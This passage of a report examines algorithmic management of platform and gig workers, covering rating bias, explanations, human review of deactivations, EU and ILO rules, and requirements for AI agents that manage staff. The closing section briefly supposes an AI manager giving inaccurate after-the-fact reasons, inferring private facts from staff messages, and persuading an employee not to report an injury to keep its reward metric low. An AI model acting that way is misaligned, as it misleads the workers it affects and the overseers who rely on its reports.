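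Workers may come to see themselves differently too. Anicich found that delivery drivers could tell themselves flattering stories about their work because nobody was there to contradict them. An agent can contradict or praise workers every day, and they may find it hard to know how much to value praise from software. They might also become less attached to their ratings, since an agent can describe their work in sentences and has less need of a score to two decimal places. If an agent truthfully tells a barista that regulars ask for her by name, she learns something about her work that a 4.9 rating couldn't show.

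## Which safeguards work?

The best-tested safeguard is a change to the rating form. When one platform replaced five stars with a thumbs up or down, the pay gap between its white and non-white workers disappeared. Researchers have also tested explanations, but they mostly measured whether workers accept them. Laws that require a human to review decisions are mostly too new to have results. The evidence for giving workers more contact and more say comes from surveys and case studies. Nobody seems to have tested any of these safeguards on an AI agent that manages people.

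### Thumbs instead of stars

Slight bias among customers can cost a worker a lot of money. In a 2025 *Nature* article, Tristan Botelho, Sora Jun and two colleagues studied a home-services platform in the United States and Canada that used customer ratings to calculate pay. Non-white workers averaged 4.72 stars and white workers 4.79, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*, yet non-white workers earned only 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned.

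The platform then switched to thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings without announcing it. In data on 100,759 jobs and nearly 70,000 ratings, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or pay after the switch. A busy season is unlikely to explain why the gap closed at that moment, since it might have changed everybody's ratings. Rice Business reports that the disparity disappeared for new workers, so people who already had star ratings may have kept some of the disadvantage.

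The researchers think customers can make small deductions with stars, such as giving four to a non-white plumber who did good work, whereas with a thumbs up or down they have to decide whether the work was good. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings*, the researchers' own summary, describes online experiments that support this. People who were reluctant to acknowledge racial inequality were more likely to give non-white workers low ratings on the five-star scale, and this tendency was weaker with thumbs.

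Racial bias also weakened when the researchers kept the stars but told people to consider only whether the work was good or bad. In the Erb Institute's *How One Simple Design Change Helped Eliminate Racial Bias in Customer Ratings*, Katherine DeCelles, one of the four researchers, calls this the most interesting discovery. A platform that wants to keep its stars could try giving customers a similar instruction. It could also stop using ratings to set pay, which would remove this cause of the pay gap however customers rated workers.

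The study covered only men and measured ratings and pay, so we don't know whether thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings make workers less anxious. They might, because a customer can't lower a worker's average with a well-meant four stars. But a mildly disappointed customer may choose a thumbs down, which counts as a complete failure. Glovo's customers in Florence rated with thumbs, and the company still ranked couriers from worst to best. A platform could test the effect by switching some cities to thumbs before others and asking workers in both groups how often they worry about a rating or redo work for free.

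### Explaining the score

Workers who can't see how a score works have to guess, and the obvious remedy is to tell them. In March 2026 the campaign group Privacy International published a set of recommendations, *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work*, which asks companies to keep a public register of every algorithm that affects assignments, evaluation, pay or continued work. Each entry would explain in ordinary language what the algorithm is for, whether it decides or only advises, where its data come from and how much each input matters. A company could publish exact weights or just rate each input's importance as high, medium or low.

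When an AI system relies on variables that nobody can describe in human terms, Privacy International wants the company to admit this, explain how it built the system and checks it for bias, and perhaps show similar cases that led to different results.

Platforms reply that disclosure invites gaming, and TalentFinder's experience supports them, since its first score stopped being useful after freelancers learned how it worked. EU law already accepts part of this argument. Wang explains that the Platform to Business Regulation requires platforms to describe their main ranking parameters but allows them to withhold details that would let people manipulate the results. However, *From threat to opportunity* cites researchers who point out that platforms use the word "gaming" to disparage what people do to get a better result, and it argues that the case against transparency may need qualifying.

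Disclosure helps cheats more when they can easily fake what the software measures. A courier who learns that turning up for booked slots counts toward his score can improve that part of it only by turning up. If he learns that orders go to the nearest phone, he can fake his location, although couriers worked that out without any official disclosure. So labeling punctuality as "low importance" helps cheats little, but publishing the signals that a fraud team looks for would help them a lot. Privacy International also suggests using collective agreements to provide information in confidence, which would let a union's expert check an unpublished formula.

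There is little direct evidence on whether openness makes workers harder to manage. Zohrabi and Johnson's *When Transparency Backfires* states that openness can sometimes increase resistance, but it describes a planned survey of 480 gig workers and reports no results. *The algorithmic management paradox*, a research review, describes a study of truck drivers in which greater transparency about monitoring and performance management was associated with a stronger sense of justice and less intention to quit. Drivers who like their employer may see it as more open, so the study doesn't show that openness led to these attitudes.

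In *When AI Becomes Your Boss* (Journal of Management Studies), Miles Yang, Candy Lu and Fang Lee Cooke report an experiment that tested two ways of explaining software's decisions to 1,107 workers from a large Chinese food delivery platform. A "local" explanation gives the reason for one decision, such as how late a delivery was, and a "counterfactual" explanation describes what would have led to a different result. Each kind alone made workers more willing to accept the decisions, but the two together reduced acceptance, apparently because workers had too much to take in.

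Whether workers accept an explanation is a doubtful measure of how good it is. The researchers illustrate their advice with two messages to Alex, a rider whose rating has dropped. The first, which they call overwhelming, cites a 15% increase in his "latency" downtown and a problem with his acceptance rate. The second, which they recommend, tells him to accept the next two orders within 30 seconds. The second message is easier to read in traffic, but it is an instruction and gives Alex nothing to dispute. If his figures are wrong because a restaurant was slow, he could discover this only from the first message.

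A platform could send Alex a short notice immediately and keep the full reasons where he can read them after his shift. This seems a sensible compromise, although nobody seems to have tested it. Relying on disclosure alone is risky. *TMI AI* (2026), from Yang and Lu's university, Macquarie, points out that a company can meet its legal duty and still exhaust workers with complex information. Companies can also choose how to measure what they disclose. *Rideshare Transparency* (2024), which turns drivers' views into policy proposals, acknowledges the risk of "transparency washing", where disclosures distract from questions about a company's power.

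### A person who can overrule the software

An explanation helps little if nobody will correct a mistake. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly half of those workers, about one respondent in seven, later cleared their names. The respondents may not be typical of platform workers, and we can't tell how many others had a good case but gave up. Still, if so many deactivations are unfounded, checking each case before closing the account could prevent a lot of lost income.

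Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, only a human being may decide to suspend or dismiss a worker. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, and workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and have it reviewed. According to Wang, these rules also cover restrictions on who gets assignments, so they apply to some workers whose accounts stay open. The directive also treats workers as employees if the platform controls their work, unless the company proves otherwise, but this rule addresses job insecurity more than algorithmic management.

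The directive also bans some uses of data altogether. Under Article 7, platforms may not use automated systems to process data about workers' emotional state or their private conversations, collect data while they aren't working or offering to work, or predict whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union. These bans protect workers in a way that explanations can't, since a courier who is told that software has judged her mood from her voice may still object to the software listening.

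Very few workers have these protections yet. On December 1, 2026, the day before the deadline, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed the necessary laws. Simet and Bacciarelli report that about half of the other 24 member states were debating legislation, and that eight, including Germany and Denmark, hadn't published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments that are late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. Nobody can yet compare deactivations or workers' fears before and after the new rules.

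Some freelancers will have weaker rights even where the laws pass. The directive's article on explanations and reviews excludes people who count as "business users" under the Platform to Business Regulation. Wang notes that they have to rely on that regulation's ranking disclosures and complaint procedures instead.

Gradual harm is also hard to review. A freelancer who slips down the search results over several months can't point to one decision that a human should have made. Wang recommends keeping records that link each change in ranking or eligibility to a date, a job category and the work available at the time. A reviewer could then compare similar periods and see whether a mistaken rating, a change in the algorithm or a fall in demand caused the drop.

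Human review can also become a formality. Suppose software recommends 1,000 deactivations, 200 of them mistaken, and a reviewer approves 98%. The reviewer has stopped only 20, so at least 180 people wrongly lose their accounts. A regulator can't detect this from the approval rate alone, because 98% would be fine if the software were nearly always right. The regulator would need a second team to investigate a random sample of cases from scratch, without seeing the software's recommendations, and compare its decisions with the reviewer's.

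Outside the EU, the International Labour Conference on June 12, 2026 adopted Convention No. 193, the first global treaty with binding standards for platform work. The vote was 406 to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The convention covers algorithmic management along with pay, safety and social security. Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No. 193* (2026) explains that it applies to self-employed workers as well as employees, which avoids one of the directive's complications. But a convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and Wang found that none had done so by early November.

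### Contact, shared data and a say in the rules

The logistics survey by Granulo and colleagues suggested that regular contact with colleagues may protect some of the helpfulness that algorithmic management seems to reduce. To show that contact was the reason, an employer would have to give randomly chosen teams paid time together and check whether they helped each other more than other teams did. For now, arranging such contact is a cheap measure with some support, and it probably suits a warehouse better than a platform whose workers live in different countries.

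The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to provide a private channel where workers can communicate and organize. This could help couriers who have no common waiting point find one another, if they believe the company isn't reading their messages. But because they compete for orders, they would still have a reason not to tell each other which restaurants are best.

Workers can also pool the data an app shows each of them separately. The Shipt Calculator, which Calacci and other researchers developed with nonprofit worker groups, tracked and shared combined figures on workers' pay. It inspired part of the audit in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's algorithmic pay. FairFare, which Calacci and colleagues later developed with a drivers' union in Colorado, estimates how much of the passenger's fare a ride-hailing company keeps. It collected data on more than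 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months.

Organizers told the researchers that FairFare had influenced the wording and passage of Colorado's Senate Bill 24-075. This 2024 law requires ride-hailing companies to give drivers more information about fares and deactivations. The organizers had an interest in the tool's success, and the bill might have passed anyway. Data from forty-five volunteers can show that a company took an unusually large share of particular fares, even though the volunteers can't represent all of Colorado's drivers.

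With a similar tool, several hundred freelancers could pool their project records and see whether the platform gave similar records different scores, as it might during a hidden test. Platforms would probably object that the same data could help freelancers game the scoring formula.

Workers need some power to make use of what they learn. *Algorithmic management and gig worker well-being* (2026) found that algorithmic management did less harm to wellbeing, through insecurity and lost autonomy, when workers believed more strongly that a union could improve their conditions ("union instrumentality"). That belief may come from having an effective union or from being a more hopeful person.

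Unions and works councils can influence software before anyone has to use it. In *Between control and participation*, Krzywdzinski (2024) traces how managers, engineers, data scientists and workers in a logistics company negotiated over algorithmic management at different phases. The wearable devices described earlier made work less intense where workers had more bargaining power, which is some of the best evidence that such influence matters. The Platform Work Directive gives workers' representatives a right to be consulted before a platform changes its systems, but not to veto the change.

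Listening to workers may also benefit companies. Martin Adam, who studies how platform workers respond to algorithmic control, argues in the University of Göttingen's *When the algorithm becomes the boss* that complaints can reveal bad rules and design flaws. He advises platforms to explain changes and give workers real ways to offer feedback and escalate problems.

Workers could also help choose what a score measures. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced riders' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were sick or on strike. Riders' representatives would probably have spotted this problem at once if the company had shown them the rule. But they might not design a score that is fair to everyone. A committee of experienced couriers might give extra weight to years of service, which would leave newcomers with the worst shifts.

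### What to require of an AI agent manager

These findings suggest five requirements for a company that lets an AI agent manage people. The evidence for them comes from other kinds of software, and most of the expected benefits are inferences:

| Requirement | What researchers have tested or observed | What is only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that an AI will manage them | In experiments, people sometimes react differently to AI and human managers | Early disclosure lets people turn the job down |
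| Keep a record of reasons that workers can contest | Short explanations made Chinese food delivery workers more accepting | A good record leads to fewer wrong decisions |
| Limit what the agent monitors | Surveys and interviews link close monitoring to stress | Limits protect workers' choices and private contact |
| Name a person who answers for dismissals | Many deactivated workers in Texas later cleared their names | A human reviewer catches an agent's mistakes |
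| Measure welfare without relying on approval alone | People's ratings of AI don't always reflect how it influenced them | Pay, injuries and departures reveal what approval hides |

A company should disclose the AI manager in the job advertisement, before anyone has spent time on an interview. It should also tell staff when it changes the AI's model or instructions, since either change could affect how the AI treats someone who arrives late.

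The agent should record its reasons when it makes a decision, because it may not give the real ones if asked a month later. A useful record would contain the rule as it stood that day, the evidence, any earlier warnings and the model version. The employee could get a two-sentence summary first and the whole record on request. In Luna's case, a log like this might have shown within weeks that the agent was issuing warnings without consulting its own attendance policy. Even a reason recorded at the time may not be the real one, so a reviewer should check the evidence as well as the explanation.

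Limits on monitoring need to cover what an agent infers as well as what it collects. An agent that reads ordinary messages about shifts might work out that someone is pregnant, or that several people are planning to complain together. A company could let the agent see the rota and sales figures but not staff conversations, and allow it to use security footage only to investigate thefts. Employees also need a way to communicate that the agent can't monitor, so they can check what it tells them about one another.

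The person responsible for a dismissal should be more independent than Luna's reviewers were, have the authority to refuse it, and examine the evidence before seeing the agent's recommendation. A company could test its reviewers by giving them a few invented cases with obvious mistakes, such as a late arrival recorded on the employee's day off. If reviewers approve those dismissals, they aren't providing much protection.

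Somebody other than the agent should collect the measures of welfare that don't depend on workers' approval, such as earnings and injury rates. If the owner rewards the agent for a low injury rate, the agent could make the shop safer, but it could also persuade an employee that a sprained wrist isn't worth reporting.
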